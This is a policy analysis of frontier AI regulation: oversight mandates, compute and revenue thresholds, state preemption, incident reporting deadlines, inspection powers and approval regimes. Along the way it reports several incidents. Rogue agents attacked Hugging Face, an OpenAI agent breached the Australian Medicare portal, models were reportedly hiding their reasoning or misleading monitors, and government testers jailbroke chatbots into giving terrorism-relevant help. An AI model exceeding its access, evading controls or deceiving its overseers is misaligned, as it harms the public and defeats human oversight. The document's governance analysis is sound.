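Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) includes an option for lawmakers to bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. The agency could still punish missing reports or a sham evaluation, but it could treat a model as too dangerous only if the developer's own assessment or an independent evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe. This would protect companies from an overzealous official, but it would leave the crucial judgement to the company and an evaluator it had engaged.

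The British MPs wanted ministers to decide. Voters can remove ministers, but a minister who has just announced a new data centre would find it hard to declare its main tenant's model too dangerous. The most defensible split is probably for legislators to set the limit on acceptable risk, since that depends on values, and for the regulator to judge from the evidence whether a given model is within it.

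### Principles and rules

Lawmakers also choose how precisely to specify what companies must do. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a principle, such as that frontier systems should be safe and secure, with a rule that developers must test for dangerous abilities by a specified protocol. Rules are easier to follow and enforce than principles and give companies more certainty about what is required, but they adapt less well as circumstances change and encourage box-ticking. The chapter recommends starting mostly with principles, having regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers apply them, and moving towards rules as knowledge improves.

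This advice assumes, among other things, that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules, and that developers can handle uncertainty. A company with a large legal department can, but a start-up may struggle. The regulator also needs enough skilled staff to argue with the companies, since principles have little effect without supervision. Deadlines, however, can be rules from the start because they don't depend on better science. Anthropic's framework, for example, would give developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident.

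### Training, internal use and release

A mandate that starts at public release would miss some of the most worrying behaviour. Under the House draft, a company can become a frontier developer as soon as it begins training a large enough model, but "deploy" means only making the model available to third parties. A duty tied to deployment would not cover a model that the developer uses only in-house, such as the research model behind most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. However, the draft counts loss of control as a critical safety incident regardless of who was using the model.

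ARI defines deployment to include internal use. Anthropic proposes that developers' six-monthly risk reports cover internal models if these are substantially riskier than the ones they sell. The EU's AI Act applies mainly to models that companies place on the market, and it is debatable how far it covers models used only inside a company.

### Counting operations and counting money

Most tests for which models fall under the law start from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model falls into this category if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. A provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding this threshold, and the European Commission can designate a model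 that falls below it.

American tests mostly use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, ten times as many, which President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI made familiar. California's law covers anyone who has trained or begun training a model above that threshold, but reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The House draft uses the same two figures, but also requires a company and its affiliates to have earned more than $50 million in the previous year to count as a frontier developer.

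ARI would cover developers that have reached 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Anthropic's test sets a lower compute threshold, 10²⁵ operations, but also requires annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion.

The argument for looking at money instead of compute is that compute is a poor measure of danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that no research finding ties 10²⁶ operations to catastrophic risk. Shortly after California's governor vetoed an earlier bill based on that threshold in 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that did better on hard problems when it had more time to think. A much smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly fell below the threshold but beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding.

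Compute is also hard to count. Developers use models to generate training data, and it is unclear whether the compute used for that should count. It is also unclear whether to count repeated work twice when a training run fails and restarts from a saved checkpoint, or how to treat a model that keeps learning after release. The House draft settles one such question by including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total, but a company just under the threshold would have a strong incentive to interpret the other gaps in its own favour.

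Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the law cover firms, selected for example by their annual spending on AI research. They estimated that only five to ten American companies were building frontier systems. Some risks, such as a disloyal employee sabotaging a safety system, come from the company rather than from any one model.

Four hypothetical firms show how much the choice of test matters. All of them offer their models in both Europe and the United States.

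- A large laboratory has trained a model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations. It earns $30 billion a year and spends $15 billion on research.
- A start-up has done one training run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations, which cost $250 million. Its research budget is $400 million and its revenue $10 million.
- A fine-tuner has downloaded a model that another company trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and released with open weights. It spent $5 million adding 10²⁴ operations of its own, and it earns $60 million.
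- A foreign provider has trained a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations. It earns $600 million from AI and spends $800 million on research.

| Test | Large laboratory | Start-up | Fine-tuner | Foreign provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Covered | Covered | Probably not | Covered |
| California | Full duties | Lighter duties | Unclear | Not covered |
| House draft | Full duties | Not covered | Unclear | Not covered |
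| ARI | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Anthropic | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

Every test covers the large laboratory. But the AI Act's presumption applies to each model separately, so it would not cover a small, capable model like o1-mini from the same company, whereas a test based on the firm could.

The start-up's exemption is the most troubling gap. Its model is well over the American compute threshold, yet neither the House draft nor Anthropic's framework covers it, because it has few customers and a modest research budget. The usual reason for exempting small firms, that compliance would ruin them, is hard to believe of a firm that can pay $250 million for a training run. ARI's test covers the start-up because it is based on training spending instead of revenue. This may not last, because once a run of this size costs less than $100 million, a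 firm that does only one a year will no longer be covered.

The House draft is ambiguous about the fine-tuner. It counts the original training run together with any modifications "the developer" makes. If the fine-tuner is the developer of the altered model, it becomes a frontier developer despite its tiny contribution, because its revenue is above $50 million. If only the original trainer counts as the developer, the fine-tuner is not one. Under its 2025 guidelines, the Commission treats a firm that modifies a model as a new provider only if the changes used more than a third of the original compute, or about 6.7 × 10²⁵ operations here.

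Neither approach reflects the danger very well, because removing a model's safeguards takes little compute. It makes more sense to put the main duty on whoever releases the weights. The House draft takes a step in that direction by listing the release of weights among the changes that can call for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. That duty doesn't help if the regulator can't reach the original developer.

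The AI Act covers the foreign provider because it applies to anyone placing a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The 10²⁶ compute tests don't cover it. If export controls on chips push Chinese companies to get more out of less compute, an American compute threshold could exclude the rivals that worry Washington most. Anthropic's thresholds would cover this firm, although a fine may be hard to enforce against a company with no American office or assets.

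Much of the trouble comes from requiring a developer to pass both a compute threshold and a spending threshold. A law could instead require either one, which would cover the start-up and the laboratory's smaller models. It would still not cover the fine-tuner and perhaps the foreign provider, so the regulator would also need a power like the Commission's to designate particular models, giving reasons that a court could review.

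Any numerical threshold will need updating. The Commission can change the 10²⁵ figure itself through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council can block. California's Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature make changes. Anthropic wants an agency to review the criteria at least once a year, and both Anthropic and ARI expect that a test of what models can do may eventually replace the compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that such a test could work yet, because experts still disagree about which abilities are dangerous and how to measure them.

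### Which existing bodies have a basis in law

The EU's AI Office has the most secure legal mandate. Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and instructs it to entrust the work to the AI Office. The Office is part of the Commission, which set it up by an internal decision in January 2024. The powers legally belong to the Commission, so the Office cannot fine anyone in its own name, but the Commission cannot drop the task without new legislation.

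Britain's AISI has no statutory basis and is part of a government department. Ministers changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name in 2025 without needing a vote in Parliament, and they could close it in much the same way.

The American centre has been renamed twice, while its powers have changed less. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name matches a September 2026 executive order that, according to TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'*, told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in non-statutory documents. The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards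 for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its work as voluntary agreements with developers, evaluations and help with voluntary standards. Its job also includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

No statute fixes the centre's place in government, so the administration can rearrange it at will. In October it was planning to move three senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee backed a bill in June to put the centre into law. The bill would make the centre harder to abolish but would not make it a regulator. The similar section in the House draft would have the centre write voluntary standards and rely largely on auditors' reports, public information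 and information that companies volunteer.

A government can put pressure on companies even without a clear mandate. ARI complains that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases "based on unspecified criteria". Yet the president's June 2026 order on advanced AI expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains. If ARI is right, companies have no statutory test they can use to challenge a blocked release, and members of the public have none they can use to challenge the release of a model they think is dangerous.

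### Vague authority in American courts

An American agency that wanted to act now might look for authority in an older, broadly worded law. For example, President Biden's 2023 order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute about industrial supply, to make developers report very large training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Supreme Court decisions since 2022 have made it riskier to rely on older laws in this way, and they would also threaten a new AI statute that was too vague.

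Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides a matter of vast economic and political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency had tried to shift electricity generation away from coal, relying on its power to identify the "best system of emission reduction". The Supreme Court held that those words were not clear enough authorisation for so large a change. A judge could easily rule the same way against an agency that halted a multibillion-dollar training run under a general duty to promote safe AI.

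Until 2024, agencies could expect judges to accept their reasonable readings of an unclear statute, a practice known as Chevron deference. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* ended that practice. If Congress now wrote "frontier model" into a law without defining it, a court, not the agency, would make the final decision on whether the fine-tuner's model qualified. Congress can still expressly authorize an agency to define a term. Judges then check that the agency stayed within the limits of that authority and reasoned sensibly.

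Congress also may not give away its power to legislate. In practice, it only has to provide an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and the Supreme Court has not struck down a federal statute for lacking one since 1935. The Court upheld another broad delegation in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), though three justices dissented. If Congress merely told an agency to make AI safe, the law would invite a challenge. The House draft's definition of acceptable risk has faults, but it would probably give enough guidance.

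Defenders of broad language reply that Congress cannot foresee what AI will do, and that a narrow statute might be out of date before the agency starts work. *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) is a good precedent for them. The Court held that the term "air pollutant" in the Clean Air Act covered greenhouse gases, even though the lawmakers who wrote it may not have appreciated the threat of global warming. Read alongside *West Virginia v. EPA*, which concerned the same Act, the case suggests that broad words can bring a new danger within a law but are an unreliable source of drastic new powers over it. Congress would do best to state any power to halt a model explicitly, and to let the agency adjust technical thresholds under criteria written into the statute.

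### Federal override of state law

A federal AI law would also have to fit around the state laws already in force. Congress can override, or "preempt", state law, and the dispute is about whether a federal AI law should be a ceiling or a floor for state requirements. Suppose federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident and a state gave them three. If the federal law were a ceiling, developers could take 15 days, but if it were a floor, the state could still require them to report within three.

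The technology industry has pressed for a single national standard. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is a poor guide to the cost of safety rules for a handful of frontier developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan have a more relevant argument for uniformity. If states count compute differently, the same model could be covered in one state but not in another.

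Congress has been reluctant to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill. In December President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, since an executive order cannot repeal them. The June 2026 House draft proposed a three-year override, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in areas such as outside audits and incident reporting.

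Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections, and on 19 November Trahan published an outline that would let more protective state laws survive. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte had not signed on to her changes.

Developers have made their own proposals. OpenAI proposed what it calls "reverse federalism", which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes as writing recent and pending state laws into federal law. In its June framework, Anthropic opposed overriding state laws unless the federal regime at least matched the framework's strongest measures. According to Baker Botts, the company's later draft bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. It is debatable whether the bill meets that condition, since it would let the government stop a model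 only in narrow circumstances and through a judge.

A federal ceiling on state rules does the most harm when the federal oversight body is weak. If Congress displaced California's reporting duties and left CAISSI with only voluntary agreements, developers would answer to nobody on those matters. ARI's formula guards against this by letting compliance with a federal requirement satisfy a state one only if the federal requirement covers the same conduct and is at least as protective. Companies would have to compare the two sets of rules line by line, but each state protection would remain until a federal one at least as strong replaced it.

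## Powers to obtain information and inspect

An oversight body with a clear mandate still has to find out what developers are doing. Legal powers that can help range from making companies publish documents about themselves to letting officials follow a company's work every day. The more intrusive powers reveal more, but they also cost more, expose more secrets and give officials more room for abuse.

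### Published documents

Large developers in California must publish their safety frameworks and describe the risks of each new frontier model when they release it. Anyone can compare what a company promised with what it did. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But the company chooses which tests to describe and in how much detail. It may also remove passages to protect trade secrets or security, as long as it gives its reasons where it can and keeps the full text for five years.

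Publication is most useful when the law requires specific information. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the experts who advised Governor Gavin Newsom in November 2026 want developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. A sharp rise would signal to outsiders that recursive self-improvement might be getting closer. A company could still understate the figure by counting some of this work as ordinary engineering.

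### Incident reports

Without a reporting duty, a company can withhold a failure or choose when to disclose it. In September 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had disclosed six more incidents and was introducing a new internal process for reporting problems. Outsiders could not tell whether there had been other incidents.

A duty to report helps only if it covers the right events. California officials said that the Hugging Face attack did not meet the state's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Under the law, a developer that loses control of a model must report this only if someone dies or is injured. Developers must also report other harm if it results from a catastrophic risk, which California defines using the same casualty and damage figures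 as the House draft. If a model deceives its developer to get around controls, the developer must report it only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends that developers also report near misses, including those during training, testing and internal use. Developers would have to preserve specified data, and independent investigators would examine serious cases. The brief notes that OpenAI notified the EU authorities about Hugging Face, but that EU rules don't require an outside investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

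GovAI also wants governments to try a safe harbour, which would protect companies that report early and candidly. American aviation has had something similar since the 1970s. Pilots can report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days. A safe harbour for AI would need similar limits, or a negligent company could use it to escape the consequences of an incident it should have prevented. The law would also need to define near misses carefully, because a small regulator could receive more reports than it can handle of agents that tried to access something off limits, failed and stopped.

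### The Medicare portal and the reporting clock

An OpenAI agent got into the Australian Medicare portal on 18 June 2026. OpenAI discovered the breach in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. The agent reached public and non-public files linked to an older data portal, according to iTnews, and the incident also affected other federal and state data repositories.

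Incident reporting deadlines differ in both length and starting point. California gives developers 15 days from discovering a critical incident, or 24 hours if they find an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, starting when the developer learns that its model was involved. The November proposal in California would shorten the state's 15-day deadline to 48 hours.

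The table shows when each deadline would have expired if the rule had covered the Medicare breach and OpenAI had immediately understood what it had found. It uses August 1 and August 31 as the earliest and latest possible dates of OpenAI's discovery.

| Deadline | If counted from the breach | If discovered on 1 August | If discovered on 31 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 15 days | 3 July | 16 August | 15 September |
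| EU code, 5 days | 23 June | 6 August | 5 September |
| New York, 72 hours | 21 June | 4 August | 3 September |
| California proposal, 48 hours | 20 June | 3 August | 2 September |

OpenAI's notice on 10 September would have met only the 15-day deadline, and only if the company discovered the breach on or after 26 August. New York's rule might have given it longer in practice, because a company can spend days investigating before it "determines" anything.

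None of these rules counts from the breach itself, since a company cannot report a breach it doesn't know about. Between 44 and 74 of the 84 days passed before OpenAI knew, and no reporting deadline would have shortened that part of the delay. The law would also have to make developers monitor their agents, keep records of what the agents do and check those records promptly, because otherwise a company that monitors less carefully has longer before it must report.

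The breach probably fell below California's current reporting threshold because nobody reported a death or injury, and New York's definition of an incident is similar. The California plan would extend disclosure to losses of control like the Hugging Face attack, according to the L.A. Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). Even then, OpenAI would have reported to officials in Sacramento, who would have had to pass the report on to officials in Canberra.

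Australia's planned law would require "rapid" notice to its own government. To be enforceable, it will need to set a deadline in hours and define when that period starts. A good rule might require a brief warning as soon as staff have reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, and a full report once they have investigated. It should also say who else must be notified. According to Information Age, the Australian Federal Police said in November that it had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened a criminal investigation.

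### Documents and interviews

A power to demand documents lets officials see internal test results, early drafts of risk assessments and messages in which engineers argued about whether to go ahead. However, officials have to know what to ask for, because a company can answer a vague request narrowly or bury the important page among thousands of others. The power also doesn't reach information that nobody wrote down.

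Interviews can reveal information missing from written records. A safety engineer can explain why a team accepted a result it had called worrying a week earlier, and separate interviews with managers and junior staff can reveal disagreements that the final report left out. But company lawyers may coach employees beforehand, and employees who own shares may worry that an honest answer would cost them money. In a company that keeps its projects separate, employees may not know what other teams are doing.

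Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model for the documentation that the Act requires it to keep, or for "any additional information that is necessary" to assess its compliance (reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*, 2024). A panel of independent scientists can also ask the Commission to send a request, but the panel must give good reasons. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before the Commission sends a request. In each request, the Commission must state the legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

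The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first requests later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. In one, the Commission asked developers how they protect their models against physical, human and AI-related threats, what outside evaluations they allow, and how they monitor models after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks about compliance.

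Accounts differ on how many companies received requests. In October, Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that the Commission was reviewing replies about safety and security from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. The Commission has not named the recipients, so outsiders cannot check whether every frontier developer had to answer the safety questions. A request makes a company put its account in writing, but does not imply that the company has broken the law. A false answer is an offence, which officials can punish without proving that a model is dangerous.

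### What each level of model access can test

Documents contain a company's own account of its model. To check that account, officials need to test the model themselves, and what they can learn depends on the kind of access they get.

Testers can check whether a product's safeguards hold by using the same public interface as customers. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok this way. Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* reports that all four refused at first but, within 12 hours, produced information that could help someone plan a terrorist attack. OpenAI replied that the GAO had tested an older version months earlier and that its safeguards had since improved.

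Testers can prove that a safeguard is breakable with one successful attempt, but they need many failed attempts to show that it rarely breaks. If they make *n* independent attempts and all of them fail, they can be 95 per cent confident only that the true success rate is below about 3/*n*. After 300 failed attempts, up to 1 per cent of similar attempts might still succeed. If the public made a million such attempts a day, 10,000 could succeed.

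Testers can't tell from a refusal whether a model is unable to help or has been trained not to. A developer that claims its model lacks a dangerous ability should therefore give testers a version that hasn't been trained to refuse. If that version can't help a biologist make a pathogen, it matters less whether someone steals the model or gets around its safeguards. Testers may still underestimate the model if they use poor prompts or tools, or if it deliberately performs badly.

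Reasoning traces, the working notes a model writes before it answers, can help show why it behaved as it did. If a developer claims that its model can be trusted with sensitive code because it passed up every chance to sabotage a test project, the traces might reveal that the model had recognised the test. Traces that seem reassuring are less reliable. *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*, in Business Standard, cites an Axios report based on unnamed sources that some advanced internal models have shown signs of hiding their reasoning or writing explanations that mislead the people monitoring them.

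Testers with access to a model's weights can retrain it slightly to see how easily its safeguards can be removed. This test is relevant to any claim that the weights are safe to release. Testers can also confirm that the model they tested is the one the company runs, and search inside it for signs of deception, though the methods for that search are still immature. They should do this work on the developer's own machines, because a leaked copy of the weights could be disastrous.

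The evidence of the Medicare breach was in records of what the agent did, so even full access to the weights would not have revealed it. A power to evaluate models should therefore also cover activity logs and the systems developers use to monitor their agents.

### Compelled evaluation under Article 92

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model after consulting a board of national representatives. The office may do this to check whether a company is complying with the Act, if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after a formal alert from the scientific panel. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations, and a company that denies them access faces fines.

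The text allows access through a programming interface (API) or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It does not mention model weights, reasoning traces or model versions that don't refuse requests, so a company might dispute a demand for them. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reported that draft procedural rules covered model weights and the infrastructure that hosts them. The Commission later adopted an implementing regulation on the procedure.

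A bigger problem for Article 92 is that it is unclear how far the Act covers unreleased models. The definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes those "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, says the rules cover the whole life of a model, according to Arab48. Her reading is easier to defend for an early version of a product than for a model the company never intends to sell.

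Britain has no equivalent power. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* reports a call for a dedicated British regulator that could compel developers to give access for testing.

### Wills's case for supervision

Under Articles 91 and 92, officials need a reason to send a request or open an evaluation. Supervisors would have a legal right to continuing access, unlike embedded evaluators, who are invited by developers. In his full paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues that because supervisors have so much discretion, governments should use supervision only when no other form of regulation can achieve the aim, the aim is important enough to outweigh the dangers of discretion, and supervision could work. He thinks frontier AI meets all three conditions.

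Wills's claim that only supervision will be enough is the most open to challenge. He expects fixed rules to become outdated as the technology changes, but governments have barely tried the alternatives to supervision. The EU sent its first information requests only in August 2026, and California has yet to adopt the 48-hour deadline or cover near misses. Those measures might be enough, but the Hugging Face attack began during a company's internal tests, when officials would have had no particular reason to ask questions.

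To show that the aim is important, Wills points to dangers such as help with weapons development, though he concedes that many of the worst risks are still speculative. He argues that this uncertainty favors supervision, because officials can watch for danger without restricting anything until they find it. Supervisors could also ask a developer to delay wide release while hospitals and other critical institutions prepare for a model's new abilities. But supervision also imposes burdens, many of which would fall on companies before anyone knew whether the danger was real.

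Wills argues that supervision can work because governments already supervise industries that know more than they do, including aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals. But supervision has a mixed record. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, its supervisors had 31 open findings against it, about three times as many as at similar banks. They had seen many of its weaknesses but had not got the bank to fix them in time. Wills's argument is therefore more convincing as a case for giving officials better information than as evidence that they will use it well.

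### Continuous and dedicated supervision

Later work building on Wills argues that supervision of frontier developers should be continuous, with a steady flow of information, and dedicated, with particular officials assigned to each company. The largest American banks send their supervisors daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports. Supervisors also hold regular meetings with everyone from board members to specialists, ask unscheduled questions, and occasionally investigate one subject in depth. A supervisor of AI developers could also receive automated feeds from the systems developers use to monitor their models.

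In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank groups. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission goes further and gives its resident inspectors offices at the power plants they oversee. AI supervisors may not need desks at the companies, since most of a developer's records are digital, and British financial regulators generally don't station staff at banks. But supervisors would have to examine model weights on site, because the weights should not leave the building.

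Periodic inspection suits AI poorly. Companies can prepare for a predictable test, and a developer may train a new model and use it internally between scheduled visits. Frontier developers are also so complex that an official who visited once a year would spend much of the visit catching up. Close supervision is expensive, but there are few companies to supervise. If the supervisor assigned each of six American developers a team the size of those at the Federal Reserve, it would need 90 to 120 people. That would be a small agency, but it would have to compete with the developers for staff.

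Supervisors usually begin by asking how well a company manages risk, without measuring the risk themselves. They might ask who can stop a training run at night and whether that person has ever done it. If a safety test produced a surprising result, they could repeat the test.

A determined company could still hide information from supervisors. Supervisors cannot read everything, so they rely on the company to sort and summarise its records. Banks forbid staff to discuss business on private messaging services so that supervisors can read staff's business messages, but managers can still talk in person. Officials who work with one company for years may also adopt its point of view, which is one way regulatory capture happens.

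Watching each company closely can also distract officials from dangers that several companies share. Critics said this of bank supervision after the 2008 financial crisis, and supervisors responded with stress tests and reviews of a single issue at many banks at once. An AI body with a stabilising mandate could do the same by asking every developer in the same month how it isolates agents during tests. Doing so after the Hugging Face attack might have shown whether other companies had the same weakness.

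### Supervising without an agreed measure of safety

Bank supervisors can check whether a bank has enough capital, and nuclear regulators can estimate how often a reactor core is likely to be damaged. No comparable measure exists for frontier models, so critics can reasonably ask what standard an AI supervisor would apply. Two officials might judge the same model differently, and a company would struggle to prove either of them wrong in court.

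Much of a supervisor's work doesn't need an agreed measure. Officials can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, whether its logs cover every agent, and how long it took to notice the last escape. The Medicare breach went unnoticed for at least six weeks, which is a serious failing under any theory of AI safety. Agreed measures also don't guarantee good oversight. Before 2008, banks and their regulators relied heavily on value at risk, an estimate of how much a bank might lose in a bad period, and it badly understated the losses to come.

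The objection is much stronger when a supervisor has to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. A company can follow excellent procedures and still build something dangerous, and officials will not learn how dangerous it is from better record-keeping. The lack of an agreed measure is a good reason for supervisors to explain such decisions in detail and revise them as the science improves, but not a good reason to deny them information that could lead to better measures.

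### Whistleblowers

Employees may know things that no document mentions and no supervisor has thought to ask about. California's law protects staff who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. However, Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, found that late amendments narrowed this protection to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A programmer on another team who noticed that someone had switched off a monitoring system might have to rely on general employment law.

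The November recommendations would extend the protection to contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters. Former employees can be especially useful witnesses because they no longer need the company's approval, though some may have a grudge. The EU's whistleblower directive already covers both groups and has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but it would probably do little to help an engineer working in San Francisco.

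Whistleblowers often see only part of what happened, and they can be wrong. Their reports are therefore most valuable to a body that can demand documents and interviews to investigate them. A body without those powers must either ignore a report or publicise an accusation that it can't check.

### Trade secrets and searches

Developers have good reason to worry about how officials handle their secrets, because a training method can be worth billions of dollars and a detailed account of a security flaw would help an attacker. California law exempts incident reports from public records requests, and the AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets, including source code. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) established that trade secrets can be property under the US Constitution, so if the government promises to keep a secret and then publishes it, it may have to compensate the owner.

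These protections limit what officials can reveal, but shouldn't stop them from seeing the material. Under the November proposal in California, licensed private verifiers would give state regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Regulators could then decide for themselves which secrets to remove before publishing the findings, which would avoid the doubts that arose when Anthropic cut METR's evidence.

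American courts give agencies considerable freedom to demand documents. Under *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), a demand is generally lawful if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the request is reasonably specific and the information is relevant. The agency doesn't need to suspect a breach. A company cannot refuse because its records might incriminate it, although an employee can refuse to answer interview questions if the answers might incriminate them personally. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Orkem* (1989), a competition case, that the Commission may demand facts and documents but may not force a company to admit an infringement.

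Entering a company's offices is harder. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner refuses them entry. They can get one without evidence of wrongdoing by showing that they chose the site under a neutral inspection plan. The Court has exempted some closely regulated industries from the warrant requirement, but in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) it counted only four, including mining and firearms dealing. In the same case, it struck down a rule that let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand, because hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced a penalty.

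Frontier AI has too short a history of regulation for lawmakers to count on an exemption from the warrant requirement. A statute that let officials enter a data centre at any time, or immediately punished a company for refusing, would invite a constitutional challenge. Congress could reduce the risk by providing for quick review by a judge and requiring companies to preserve their logs during the review. In an emergency, officials can sometimes enter without a warrant.

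Articles 91 and 92 of the EU AI Act include no express right to enter a developer's offices or interview its staff, whereas EU competition law has long allowed unannounced inspections. Even with such a right, European officials could not search a building in San Francisco without American cooperation. To get most frontier developers to cooperate, the Commission has to rely on their wish to keep selling in Europe.

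## Powers to stop, restrict and penalise

Inspectors who find a dangerous model need a way to stop it. A legislature can require developers to get approval before release, or it can let them go ahead unless an official issues a stop order. The choice matters most when the regulator is short of staff, behind schedule or afraid of the company, because it may then fail to act, which blocks the release under the first rule and allows it under the second.

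### Approval and stop orders

American drug companies cannot market a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts their evidence that it is safe and effective. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argues that the FDA is effective because it controls entry to the market. A company that wants to sell has a strong incentive to run the tests and hand over the results. A regulator that can only order sales to stop has to find the problem, gather the evidence and defend its decision while the product stays on sale.

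An approval body with too few engineers delays safe models along with dangerous ones, and the people who would have benefited from the safe ones may never know it. If the same body could only issue stop orders, it would let dangerous models through. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) consider requiring approval before training, before publishing a model's weights, and before offering access through an API. They think American courts would probably accept such a regime if Congress created it, but they worry that agencies' procedures are too slow for AI. The timing of approval also matters, since approval before public release would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack.

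China comes closest to requiring approval. Since August 2023, companies have had to complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice, officials test the service, and the company waits for them to accept the filing before launching. Under technical guidance from 2024, the service should give acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of a sample of test questions. Much of the testing concerns political content, so the system is evidence that a government can vet models before release, but weaker evidence that vetting catches catastrophic risks. The rules exempt models that a company does not offer to the public in China.

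OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, resembles an approval regime but includes no power to refuse approval. It would require the most capable models to undergo evaluation by CAISI, the American testing centre, before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards, but the developer would decide whether to release the model, even after a bad result, and would publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed its deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

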